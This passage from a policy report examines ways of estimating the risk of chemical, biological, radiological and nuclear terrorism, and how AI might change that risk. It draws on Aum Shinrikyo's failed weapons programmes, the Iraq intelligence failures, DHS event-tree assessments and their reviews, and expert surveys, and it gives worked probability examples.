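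The nuclear effort hardly got started. The cult bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium. Members also wanted plasma guns and giant mirrors in space. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame the failures of the cult's nuclear and chemical engineering on fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leadership.

The cult had partial success with chemical weapons, which it developed alongside biological agents and eventually in place of them. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the interview project, thought biological and chemical work required different abilities. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him: "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria". A trained chemist can rely more on written instructions.

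Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed even though the cult spent millions of dollars on it. The head of the program had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked experience with bacteria. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people had alleged. Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

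Bleek is more cautious, because Aum's incompetence mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task, and a more competent group might do better. Aum also kept trying for years after its first failures, so a failed attack can be a warning of a later one. The cult seems to have been bad at learning from failure, since it went on to large-scale production without evidence that it had a harmful agent. An honest expert could have pointed this out, and might have helped the cult improve or persuaded it to give up sooner.

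Aum's weapons programmes affected each other mainly through the people in charge. The same leader's whims hurt all of them, and one police operation interrupted two of them. There is little sign that progress on one weapon made another technically easier.

### What a state could do that Aum could not

The Soviet Union had most of what Aum lacked, including experienced specialists, large factories and no need to hide from its own police, but it still found anthrax weapons difficult to produce. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Russian institute designed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce it until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three of the project's five years,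 and the product differed from the original.

The instructions were correct and the people reading them were professionals, but they lacked practical skill. The state overcame this by moving the designers to Kazakhstan and paying for years of disappointing results. A small group usually can't do either, so a skill shortage that delays a state may stop a group altogether. This is one reason to estimate the risks from states and small groups separately.

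### The Iraqi weapons that did not exist

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, and was producing chemical weapons again. The judgement helped to justify the invasion of March 2003. Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that Charles Duelfer, the CIA's adviser to the post-war search, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments", according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*.

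Part of the mistake was already visible in 1999, when US intelligence agencies told Congress that they had no direct evidence that Iraq had been rebuilding its weapons programmes since the previous year's air strikes, but considered it likely because of Iraq's past behaviour. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* reproduces this assessment. The inference had some basis, since Iraq had once had real programmes. But an analyst who expects a hidden programme can interpret a lack of evidence as good concealment.

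The agencies relied heavily on an informant code-named Curveball for the biological claims. In findings excerpted in OnTheIssues' *The Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005), the commission faults the Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service for not even trying to validate his reporting. It also criticises analysts for resisting signs that he was unreliable, because his reports supported what they already assumed.

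The Iraqi case also shows a danger in combining assessments of different weapons. The agencies' nuclear, biological and chemical judgements failed together, and the agreement between them was weaker evidence than it looked. In a hypothetical example, three judgements each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If all three depend on one assumption about a government's intentions, and that assumption has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all three are wrong can be as high as 20 per cent.

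### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

Ouagrham-Gormley uses the Soviet case to argue that problems with skill and organisation have held back weapons programmes more than missing information has. Some tacit knowledge is personal and even unconscious, and people pick it up by working side by side. Other tacit knowledge belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Secret programmes often organise their work badly because they restrict who may talk to whom.

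On this view, better instructions from an AI system do not replace expertise, because a beginner may not notice when they are wrong, and even correct ones need adapting to local equipment and conditions. Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that most assessments stop at the design of an agent, although producing, storing and spreading it require different skills and a failure at any stage can ruin the others. People have predicted since the 1980s that some new technology would make expertise unnecessary, and so far they have been wrong.

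In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) of RAND argue that tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier to making biological weapons. They divide practical skill into smaller elements and argue that AI can explain these in words. In their test conversations, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task, but this doesn't show whether a beginner could follow it.

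Their historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who successfully carried out complex chemical work to make explosives. The example is weaker than it appears. If Danzig is right, written instructions help most in chemistry. Breivik also advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but he attacked with a bomb and guns, and Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained anthrax.

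The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes the more moderate view that general-purpose AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. Help with diagnosing a failed experiment is probably the most important of these, because a beginner would otherwise ask an experienced colleague for it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) goes further, suggesting that AI may be materially lowering the old expertise barrier, although its participants worked only on computers.

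People also disagree about how much skill ordinary laboratory work needs. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn through apprenticeship and repeated failure. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was somewhat exaggerated, that basic coordination and first-year college training were enough for most tasks, and that Aum's incompetence was too unusual to generalise from. The reader cited a 1984 attack in Oregon by followers of the guru Rajneesh as more methodical. The Maryland event database omits that attack because its records begin in 1990.

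Automation is the more serious challenge to Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, because the user does not have to learn the skill at all. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn ordinary requests into experiments and run the equipment. Much of the expertise came from the people who built the laboratory, so the person making a request needs less of it. Staff still prepared materials, dealt with some breakdowns and interpreted some results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells.

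Olvera notes that automated laboratories still need experts to adjust them for each new kind of work. But even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. If that happens, the main barrier will be access to a suitable laboratory. Governments would find access easier to control than knowledge, provided such laboratories remained few and checked their customers.

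### Possible and plausible attacks

Arnold and Mauroni think American policy has come to rely on imagined attacks instead of observed ones. In their account, advisers with experience of weapons of mass destruction guided Cold War debates, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people from neighbouring fields replaced them and relied on untested scenarios. Policymakers lost interest when Iraq turned out to have no such weapons, and later had to improvise when Syria used chemical weapons. Despite the alarm, the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for 20 years.

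Arnold and Mauroni see the same pattern in claims that anyone with a chatbot could become a bioterrorist. Recent office closures have removed some of the people who might have challenged such claims. The two want officials to use historical data more often, and to have a threat assessment or another decision framework that goes beyond showing that something can be done before new dangers replace existing ones as priorities.

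The Maryland data support much of this. Attackers have overwhelmingly chosen chemicals, and few had the skills that the most frightening scenarios require. But Arnold and Mauroni also assert that unconventional threats have changed form without becoming more complex or dangerous. Past attacks can't show that, because a new capability may exist for some time before anyone uses it.

Sherwood-Randall makes the opposing case in the interview with Goldsmith. As she recalls, the official review of the September 2001 attacks listed "a failure of imagination" first among four reasons nobody prevented them. A record of attacks made without modern AI cannot show the limits of what attackers could do with it. But when Goldsmith asked how much more capable AI makes a lone attacker, she could not give a figure.

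In 2001 officials considered too narrow a range of threats, and in 2002 they believed Iraq had weapons that did not exist. A general instruction to take scenarios more seriously, or less, would have helped with only one of these failures. It would be more useful to decide in advance what evidence should raise or lower confidence in a scenario, which the agencies did not do well with the Iraqi informant known as Curveball.

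Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, accept that AI has lowered the barriers to engineering a pandemic, but think the response focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and gives less attention to states, organised groups and chemical attacks. They warn that someone who explores AI for a chemical attack may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum did the reverse, turning to chemicals after its biological attempts failed, but the less ambitious attempt would be worth noticing in either case.

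### What a lack of attacks can prove

The 284 attacks in the Maryland database are known to have killed 546 people in total, so none is known to have killed 1,000. The number of deaths is unknown for 28 of the attacks, but a toll that large would almost certainly have been noticed.

If attacks happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). This chance is 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, and smaller at higher rates. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate, which is different from a best estimate. The table applies this limit to complete years up to the end of 2023.

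| Type of non-state attack | Years without one | Upper limit per year | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any CBRN attack that kills 1,000 people | 34 | 0.09 | 11 years |
| Radiological attack | 14 | 0.21 | 5 years |
| Biological attack with an agent other than a toxin | 12 | 0.25 | 4 years |

The two lower rows leave out attacks before the quiet period, which an analyst who assumed a constant rate would have to count. The top row avoids that problem but still allows a wide range of rates. At its upper limit, the chance of at least one such attack in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−0.88), or nearly 60 per cent. Thirty-four quiet years are also consistent with a chance close to zero.

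The calculation also assumes that the record is complete. An analyst in 1994 would have counted no biological attacks by Aum, although the cult had already made several and the police had samples from one. A failed attack may leave few traces, and doctors might mistake a successful one for a natural outbreak.

Changing technology causes a deeper problem because the rate of attacks is no longer constant. Suppose AI began to help attackers three years ago and there has been no attack on this scale since. Only those three years describe the new conditions, and they give an upper limit of 3/3, or one attack a year, which is too high to be informative. The analyst can still use the older years by assuming how much AI has changed the rate. If it has tripled the rate, the limit in the top row rises from 0.09 to about 0.26 a year. But the tripling is a guess, and the analyst can't get a better estimate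 from the historical record.

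## Risk formulas and event trees

When analysts cannot get a figure from the historical record, they often break the risk into parts, estimate each part and combine the results. The simplest version multiplies three numbers. A more elaborate version, the event tree, splits an attack into successive steps and gives each branch a probability. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used both.

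### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) used the simple version of the risk formula in its May 2026 report on AI: Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat covers who might cause harm, with what intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that would let them succeed, and consequence means the harm that would follow. To calculate risk, analysts usually treat threat as the probability of an attack and vulnerability as the probability that an attempted attack succeeds.

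In an invented example, an attack has a 10 per cent chance of occurring in a given year and a 20 per cent chance of succeeding if it occurs, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 20 a year. If AI raises each factor by half, the expected number becomes 0.15 × 0.3 × 1,500, or 67.5 a year, which is 3.375 times as high. Three specialists who each studied one factor might all report only a moderate change.

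AI can also help defenders. If it raises the threat by half but cuts vulnerability by a third, the two changes cancel out. The calculation works only while the probabilities are fairly low, because no probability can exceed 1. A vulnerability of 0.8, for example, can't rise by half.

FAS uses the formula mainly to find places to intervene. Polio vaccination made populations less vulnerable and left the virus fewer chances to spread, which greatly reduced the risk without eliminating the virus. During the Cold War, hotlines made it less likely that governments would misread each other. Later treaties such as New START tried to limit the possible harm by capping arsenals.

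FAS warns that the formula is a rule of thumb, not a literal equation. Attackers adapt, weak points move when defences change, and the consequences of one event can affect what people do next. FAS's short guide for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, drops the multiplication and calls risk "a function of" the three factors, which is a safer claim but no longer produces a number.

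### When the factors depend on each other

The main objection to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is that the formula ignores correlations among them. Cox (2008) made this objection in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, long before the debate about AI. A small invented example shows how much these correlations can matter.

Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, threat is 0.1 and vulnerability is 0.2. In the second, threat is 0.5 and vulnerability is 0.8. An analyst who multiplies the average threat (0.3) by the average vulnerability (0.5) gets 0.15. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives 0.21. If the two vulnerabilities were swapped, the second method would give 0.09, while the first would still give 0.15.

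| | First case | Second case | Average of the two products |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threat goes with high vulnerability | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.21 |
| High threat goes with low vulnerability | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.09 |

The averages are the same in both rows, so the shortcut gives 0.15 each time. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, the shortcut gives 150 expected deaths, but the correct figure is 210 for the first row and 90 for the second. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.06 in the first row and −0.06 in the second.

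Attackers who study their targets look for places where defences are weak and the harm would be great, so threat rises with vulnerability and consequence. Governments can reverse the link between threat and vulnerability by concentrating their defences where they expect an attack. If a government protects one target and the attacker turns to another, the original estimate of threat is out of date.

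The National Research Council, which conducted studies for the US National Academies, came to much the same view in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). It considered the three factors a sensible way to organise information but called their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Analysts could in principle estimate how each factor depends on the others and still multiply them, but that would not capture how a choice affecting one factor feeds back into the others.

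Analysts who ignore how attackers react to a defence overstate its value if attackers move to another target, and understate it if the defence leads them to give up.

Multiplication works much better for floods. Engineers can estimate how often a river reaches a given height, how likely a levee is to fail at that height, and how much damage the water would do. A river is not more likely to rise because a levee is weak, whereas an attacker may choose a target because it is weak. The National Research Council judged DHS's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. The factors are still not fully independent, because better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage if the levee fails.

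In practice, officials sometimes simplified the formula heavily. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency used risk to divide homeland security grants, it set vulnerability at 1 for every applicant because it lacked the staff to assess them all. For most of these programmes, it gave threat a weight of 20 per cent and consequence 80 per cent. Population dominated the consequence score, so areas with more people generally received more money.

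Other scores looked more exact than they were, and multiplying them doesn't make them more meaningful. DHS staff gave a high metal fence with barbed wire a protection score of 71 and a six-foot wooden fence a 13, but none of them could tell the reviewers whether the ratio between the two meant anything.

### Attackers who do their own research

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a problem beyond correlation, which is that an attacker may react to the defender's risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they look too difficult. The attacker then chooses the third, so the two ranked most likely have no chance of happening. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose whichever attack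 they thought most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would predict the attack just as well.

Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can learn things the defender does not know. Brown and Cox imagine two attacks. Both sides initially believe that A has a 30 per cent chance of success and B has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the toll of one attack to 100,000 by spending the whole budget on it, or cut the toll of each to 200,000 by splitting the budget. The attacker wants only to succeed and can make one attempt.

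The table gives the expected deaths for three levels of knowledge, calculated from their figures.

| What the attacker can find out in advance | Defend only against B | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can learn nothing, B is the obvious choice and the defender should concentrate on it. But if the attacker can test B, there is a 40 per cent chance that the attacker will discover it would fail and switch to A, which the defender has left unprotected. A defender who does not know what the attacker can learn would do better to protect against both, which limits the worst result to 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox call this robust optimisation, which means choosing the plan whose worst expected result is least bad.

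One of their conclusions is less convincing. They suggest that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both attacks, because the chance of any attempt falls to 72 per cent. But this attacker strikes only when success is certain, so the chance of a successful attack is also 72 per cent, up from 60 per cent with no research. The number of deaths may therefore not fall, even though an attempt is less likely.

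The example is relevant to AI because a system that helps an attacker compare options could change which attack is most likely, even if it made no attack easier to carry out. A test of how well the system helps with one option would miss that effect.

### The bioterrorism event tree of 2006

DHS's 2006 Biological Threat Risk Assessment was far more detailed than a product of three numbers. The department based it on methods from nuclear reactor safety, a field that had used probabilities to assess accidents since the 1970s. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a critical review the National Academies published in 2008, explains how the assessment worked.

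An event tree starts at a single point and branches at each uncertain step. In a simplified example, a group has a 50 per cent chance of obtaining an agent, then a 20 per cent chance of producing enough of it, then a 50 per cent chance of avoiding arrest. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the probability of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. If an attack at the end of that path would kill 1,000 people, the path adds 50 expected deaths to the total.

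The real tree had 17 stages. It began with how often terrorists might attempt an attack, what kind of target they would choose and which of 28 biological agents they would use. Later stages covered acquiring, producing and transporting the agent, carrying out the attack and perhaps repeating it. At five stages, the authorities had a chance to stop or detect the attack. The first three stages alone allowed 896 combinations, and all 17 allowed about a billion. Many paths ended early, so the number of scenarios for a single agent ranged from 1,184 to 192,928.

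For each agent, the calculation went roughly as follows:

1. Analysts assumed that the attackers had already chosen the agent.
2. At every branch they drew a probability from a range that experts had supplied. Most of these experts worked for the contractor, Battelle Memorial Institute.
3. They multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the results with estimates of how many people would die.
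4. They repeated the calculation 500 times with newly drawn probabilities, recording the average and the 5th and 95th percentiles.
5. They combined the results for all 28 agents, using the estimated chance that attackers would choose each one, and rescaled the averages to add up to 1.

The main product was a ranking of the 28 agents. A typical path for an agent had a probability of around one in ten billion and led to tens of thousands of deaths or more, so it contributed only a few millionths of an expected death. The total was the sum of a great many such paths, so small errors in the same direction could add up to a large one.

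### What the reviewers found

In 2006, DHS commissioned a review of its own bioterrorism risk assessment. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to basic questions about how to model terrorist behaviour.

One mistake was in the assessment's formula for repeated attacks. If attackers who have succeeded once have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding again each time, they will carry out an average of 10 attacks, or 1/(1 − 0.9), before someone stops them. The formula gave 1.25. After the National Academies committee pointed out the error, the analysts proposed a new formula, which gave 91. The committee chose 90 per cent only as an illustration, but the model multiplied deaths by the number of attacks, so an error in that number would cause a proportional error in the estimated deaths.

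The rescaling at the end hid useful information. If three agents have expected deaths of 60, 30 and 10, their rescaled risks are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Better detection and treatment might cut expected deaths from each agent to a third, but the rescaled figures would stay the same. DHS did not disclose the number it had divided by, so the committee could not recover the original estimates. A ranking can help an official choose between two vaccines, but the official needs the original estimates to decide whether either is worth the money.

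The committee also thought the analysts had made the tree needlessly complicated. The analysts asked experts for a range for each probability, although only the average of each range affected the overall distribution of deaths. Using only averages is safe when uncertainty about one step is unrelated to uncertainty about the next, but it can fail when both depend on the same unknown. Suppose a group is equally likely to be skilled, with a 0.9 chance of passing each of two steps, or unskilled, with a 0.1 chance. The average at each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the true chance of passing both is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41. Starting the tree with a branch for the group's skill would solve the problem.

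The most serious complaint was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events with probabilities fixed in advance. If scientists discovered that an agent was much more harmful than they had thought, the estimated deaths would change but the chance of terrorists choosing it would not. Experts had to guess how attackers would behave, which the model should have calculated.

The analysts assessed the 28 agents one at a time, so the model also left out attacks with more than one agent. It counted only immediate deaths, not illness or economic damage. These limits matter for the study of convergence because analysts could have made every probability more accurate without learning how two dangers interact.

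In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the National Academies' review, the committee advised officials not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the problems. It also advised DHS not to extend the existing method to chemical or radioactive threats.

DHS accepted some of this and disputed the rest. In its public *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, it promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later versions, planned for every two years. In a separate technical reply, DHS objected that parts of the review went well beyond the committee's task of examining methods, and that many key recommendations had barely changed since an interim report. The DHS attachments included a poll of risk and decision experts and a literature review on using probabilities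 to model intelligent adversaries.

Specialists disagreed among themselves about how far probabilities could be used to assess terrorism risk. Some argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or a faulty valve, and that expected losses are a useful first indication of risk. According to the National Research Council, others accepted ordinary probabilities when a scenario was narrow enough. This seems reasonable for estimating whether a detector would pick up a particular release, but it is harder to defend when attackers can see the detector and change their plans.

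### Models in which attackers choose

The National Academies committee proposed three kinds of model in which terrorists make choices, and exercises in which a "red team" plays the attackers.

The smallest change would be to turn the event tree into a decision tree. Chance would still determine whether equipment worked or police noticed a plot, but at each decision the attacker would take the option with the highest expected damage. In an invented case, an attack on one target would cause 100 deaths and an attack on another would cause 80. Experts estimate a 70 per cent chance that the attacker chooses the first target and a 30 per cent chance that he chooses the second, so the event tree gives 94 expected deaths. The government then protects the first target well enough to cut its toll to 20. If the odds are left unchanged, the event tree now gives 38. But an attacker who wants to kill as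 many people as possible will switch to the second target and kill 80. The defence therefore reduces expected deaths by 20 in the decision tree, compared with 56 in the event tree.

A second model adds the government's choices. The government invests first, the attacker observes the investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the harm with what it has bought. If *D* is the damage from attack *a* under defence plan *d*, and *M* is the most damage the response can prevent, the government looks for the plan that minimises the largest value of *D*(*d*,*a*) − *M*(*d*,*a*). The calculation then produces the likelihood of each attack, so experts do not have to guess it beforehand.

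This model also has implications for what a government should keep secret. Large investments such as vaccine stockpiles are hard to hide, but an attacker may not know how well the government can respond. The committee thought this ability worth concealing only if knowing about it would change which attack looked best to the attacker. Deterrence by resilience, which Sherwood-Randall's team prefers, requires the government to reveal its defences, because attackers can be discouraged only by defences they know about.

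The third model uses game theory. Analysts run the game many times with different estimates of the possible losses, and count how often each defence is the best choice. This keeps them from dismissing a threat that is almost as serious as the leading one.

These models can overestimate how clever attackers are. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, was hardly maximising expected damage with its unproven biological agents. A model of a perfectly informed attacker is useful for planning against the worst case but is a poor forecast of what most groups will do. In 2010 the National Research Council acknowledged that analysts had not yet developed full game-theory models for realistically complex problems. It also quoted JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, which had concluded that no one can validate a model predicting rare events that have never happened. That criticism applies to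 both event trees and the models that replace them.

### The integrated CBRN assessment

While reviewers were questioning the biological model, DHS was extending its work to other weapons. A presidential directive had required it to assess all forms of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism together. The resulting 2008 integrated assessment built on the biological assessment and a similar one for chemicals.

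The health department, an obvious user of the assessment, declined to rely on it. Its biomedical research authority, BARDA, which helps develop and buy medicines for emergencies, received a document without the underlying software or data, so its staff could not change an assumption and see how the results changed. For example, they wanted to group all the attacks that would leave patients needing help to breathe, because the same preparations would work for several agents. They also found that the chemical report did not give the assumed amount of agent in a release. According to a DHS representative, the Pentagon, the Food and Drug Administration and the White House's homeland security staff were satisfied with the biological assessment. The National Research Council did not think their satisfaction answered BARDA's complaints.

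BARDA's request suggests that it may be easier to identify measures that help against several dangers than to forecast those dangers jointly. An official can see that hospitals could use the same equipment in a chemical attack and an outbreak without knowing the exact odds of either. The Council was also more hopeful about comparing such measures than about combining the dangers in one figure. It noted that preparedness grants had helped double the number of epidemiologists and other specialists working on emergencies between 2001 and 2006, and that they were useful in natural outbreaks too.

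The Council considered it unwise for DHS, at least with the methods it had, to pursue fully "integrated" risk analysis, by which the Council meant measuring every risk on one scale. It preferred "comparative" analysis, in which officials look at risks side by side but may use different measures for each. Either kind of analysis can omit how one danger changes another. For example, an integrated assessment could score biological terrorism at 7 and nuclear terrorism at 4 without considering that an outbreak might make a nuclear crisis more likely.

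### How officials used the assessments

Between 2004 and January 2012, DHS spent at least $70 million on more than 20 CBRN risk assessments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined whether the assessments had influenced 12 emergency response plans. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that planners had used them directly in two. Officials said the assessments had provided background for another seven, but could not document it. Planners did not use them for the other three, and for two of those, officials did not know the assessments existed.

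The assessments had some practical value. Officials used them to check that BioWatch, a programme for detecting biological agents, could generally detect the ones ranked most dangerous. The auditors also found the plans broadly consistent with the assessments, but this could be because both relied on the same assumptions.

GAO asked for written rules on when officials should consult the assessments. DHS agreed, but by April 2016 it had put the rules on hold indefinitely while it worked on new tools. The tools would estimate how much CBRN terrorism risk each of 102 DHS programmes could remove, and help officials choose the best combination. GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented.

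Cooperation with the health department went somewhat better. In late 2012 the two departments signed a joint plan for assessing individual threats, as GAO recorded in a follow-up to an earlier audit.

No method clearly replaced the event tree. In 2010 the National Research Council found that DHS had responded incrementally to the earlier criticism and still planned to represent attackers' decisions with estimated probabilities. By 2011 DHS was producing an Integrated Terrorism Risk Assessment. An official page archived in December 2020, *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, shows that the department still led the threat and risk assessments behind federal decisions on emergency medicines. The detailed results are secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far the later models account for attackers adapting.

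In 2016 the DHS policy office also asked RAND to identify the greatest natural and human-made risks to homeland security. The RAND (2018) report describes the method and presents summary sheets on the hazards. The assessment was a way to set priorities across the department and did not replace the biological model.

### Lists of hazards and the links between them

Three more recent studies also avoid reducing risk to a single number. One of them, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (National Academies, 2018), rates what someone might do with new biological techniques. The ratings are based on how easy a technique is to use, how well the result would work as a weapon, what skills and resources the user would need, and how well defenders could prevent or limit the harm. Each possible use receives a relative level of concern, and re-creating known viruses is among the highest.

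The framework comes closest to modelling convergence where it identifies barriers to a technique and developments that could remove them. If AI made a scarce skill less necessary, an analyst could revise the rating for user requirements and see whether the overall concern changed. But the framework does not cover the probability of an attack or its possible effect on a rivalry between states.

The National Academies also reviewed methods for analyzing nuclear risk in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), but did not estimate the risk itself. Nuclear analysts face many of the same difficulties as biodefense analysts, including few relevant events and a heavy dependence on human decisions. A nuclear model could include an outbreak as one possible cause of a crisis, but only if an analyst thought to add it.

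RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which Congress required in a 2022 law, covers six hazards: nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and AI. It also describes AI as something that could worsen other risks, including nuclear war and pandemics. It treats this interaction qualitatively and does not calculate how much more likely nuclear war would become during a pandemic, or how much AI would change that figure.

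Of these approaches, the event tree is technically the best suited to such a calculation, because the odds at each branch can depend on what came before. In the example from the start of this report, the yearly chance of a nuclear crisis rises from 2 to 6 per cent if there is a serious outbreak. An analyst could represent this by branching first on whether the outbreak occurs, then assigning different odds of a nuclear crisis to each branch. But no historical record provides the 6 per cent figure, so for now it would have to come from expert judgement.

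## Expert surveys and forecasts

When analysts cannot derive a probability from records, they often ask specialists to estimate it. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this. The organisers choose the experts, word the questions, sometimes let the experts revise their answers, and then combine the results. Each of these choices can change the final figure.

### How an elicitation works

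In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2024), Booker, Baxter and Scouras give detailed advice on running an expert elicitation. They recommend starting with an adviser from the field who can identify other experts and try out the draft questions. They also recommend choosing a panel that covers the range of views in the field, rather than only people the organisers already know, and having experts answer only questions within their own speciality.

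Experts who agree about the world can still give different numbers if they interpret a question differently. An expert asked about a "major" attack with "numerous" deaths, for example, has to guess how many deaths that means. Booker and colleagues suggest breaking broad questions into parts, asking for a best estimate and then a low and a high one, and recording the reasoning. The answer format also matters, since someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000 will struggle to express that on a form designed for whole percentages.

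In a Delphi survey, experts answer separately, see the group's answers and may then revise their own. This makes it harder for one senior person to sway the rest. But an expert may move towards the middle after learning something or merely to avoid standing out, and the revised number looks the same either way. The rounds also do not always produce agreement. Crystal Boddie and colleagues used the method to ask 59 experts about biological weapons and found quite diverse opinions, according to Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*.

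The organisers must then combine the answers. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 20 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 0.3 per cent. The average is about 4.3 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from one person. The median keeps a single extreme answer from dominating the result, but it would still be 0.3 per cent if that person had said 2 per cent or 90 per cent. An official who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the average.

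### The National Defense University survey

The National Defense University's convergence study included an early attempt to rate several technologies on the same scales. Bajema and colleagues invited about 3,500 specialists to take a survey that ran from 30 June to 31 December 2016. Of these, 176 agreed and 120 finished. The published response rate of 68 per cent is the share of those who agreed that went on to finish, but only about 3 per cent of everyone invited did so.

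The respondents scored five technologies from 1 to 7. "Nuclear technology" meant new reactors, fusion and new ways to produce weapons-usable material, not existing bombs. Some questions covered misuse, including how easily different kinds of attacker could obtain a technology and how much harm it could do. Others covered "governability", or how well governments could control the technology. The survey's designers treated convergence with other technologies as a factor that makes control harder.

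| | Misuse by advanced states | Misuse by non-state groups | Potential harm | Convergence | Governability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biology | 5.33 | 3.95 | 5.93 | 5.13 | 3.03 |
| Nuclear technology | 5.25 | 3.27 | 4.55 | 3.47 | 5.86 |
| Advanced robotics | 5.13 | 2.93 | 4.41 | 5.38 | 4.04 |
| Nanotechnology | 4.87 | 2.69 | 6.52 | 4.82 | 3.88 |
| 3D printing | 4.40 | 3.51 | 3.59 | 5.30 | 3.03 |

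Synthetic biology had the highest misuse score for every kind of attacker. But respondents worried much more about advanced states than about non-state groups, and Bajema concluded that the results did not support the "current hype" about these groups using gene editing to make weapons.

The score for harm from nanotechnology is hard to trust. It is far above the nuclear score, yet none of the six specific nanotechnologies in the survey reached 5 on any measure. Respondents may have been rating a vague idea of what the field could become, and Bajema suggests something similar. Many also knew little about the technologies they were scoring. Well over half called themselves uninformed or "informed laymen" on robotics, and the same was true of nuclear technology.

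The survey included AI only in its robotics category. When respondents ranked the technologies in that category by risk of misuse, 78 per cent put drones first and about 12 per cent put one of the two kinds of AI first. The ranking is a useful record of what specialists worried about in 2016 but a poor guide to AI's risks now.

The survey is also of limited use for studying combinations, although it was part of a convergence study. Each technology received one convergence score, and nobody rated particular pairs. Robotics' score of 5.38 shows that experts saw it combining with other fields, but not which combinations they thought dangerous. Bajema called the survey a Delphi, though the results slides describe a single questionnaire and mention no second round.

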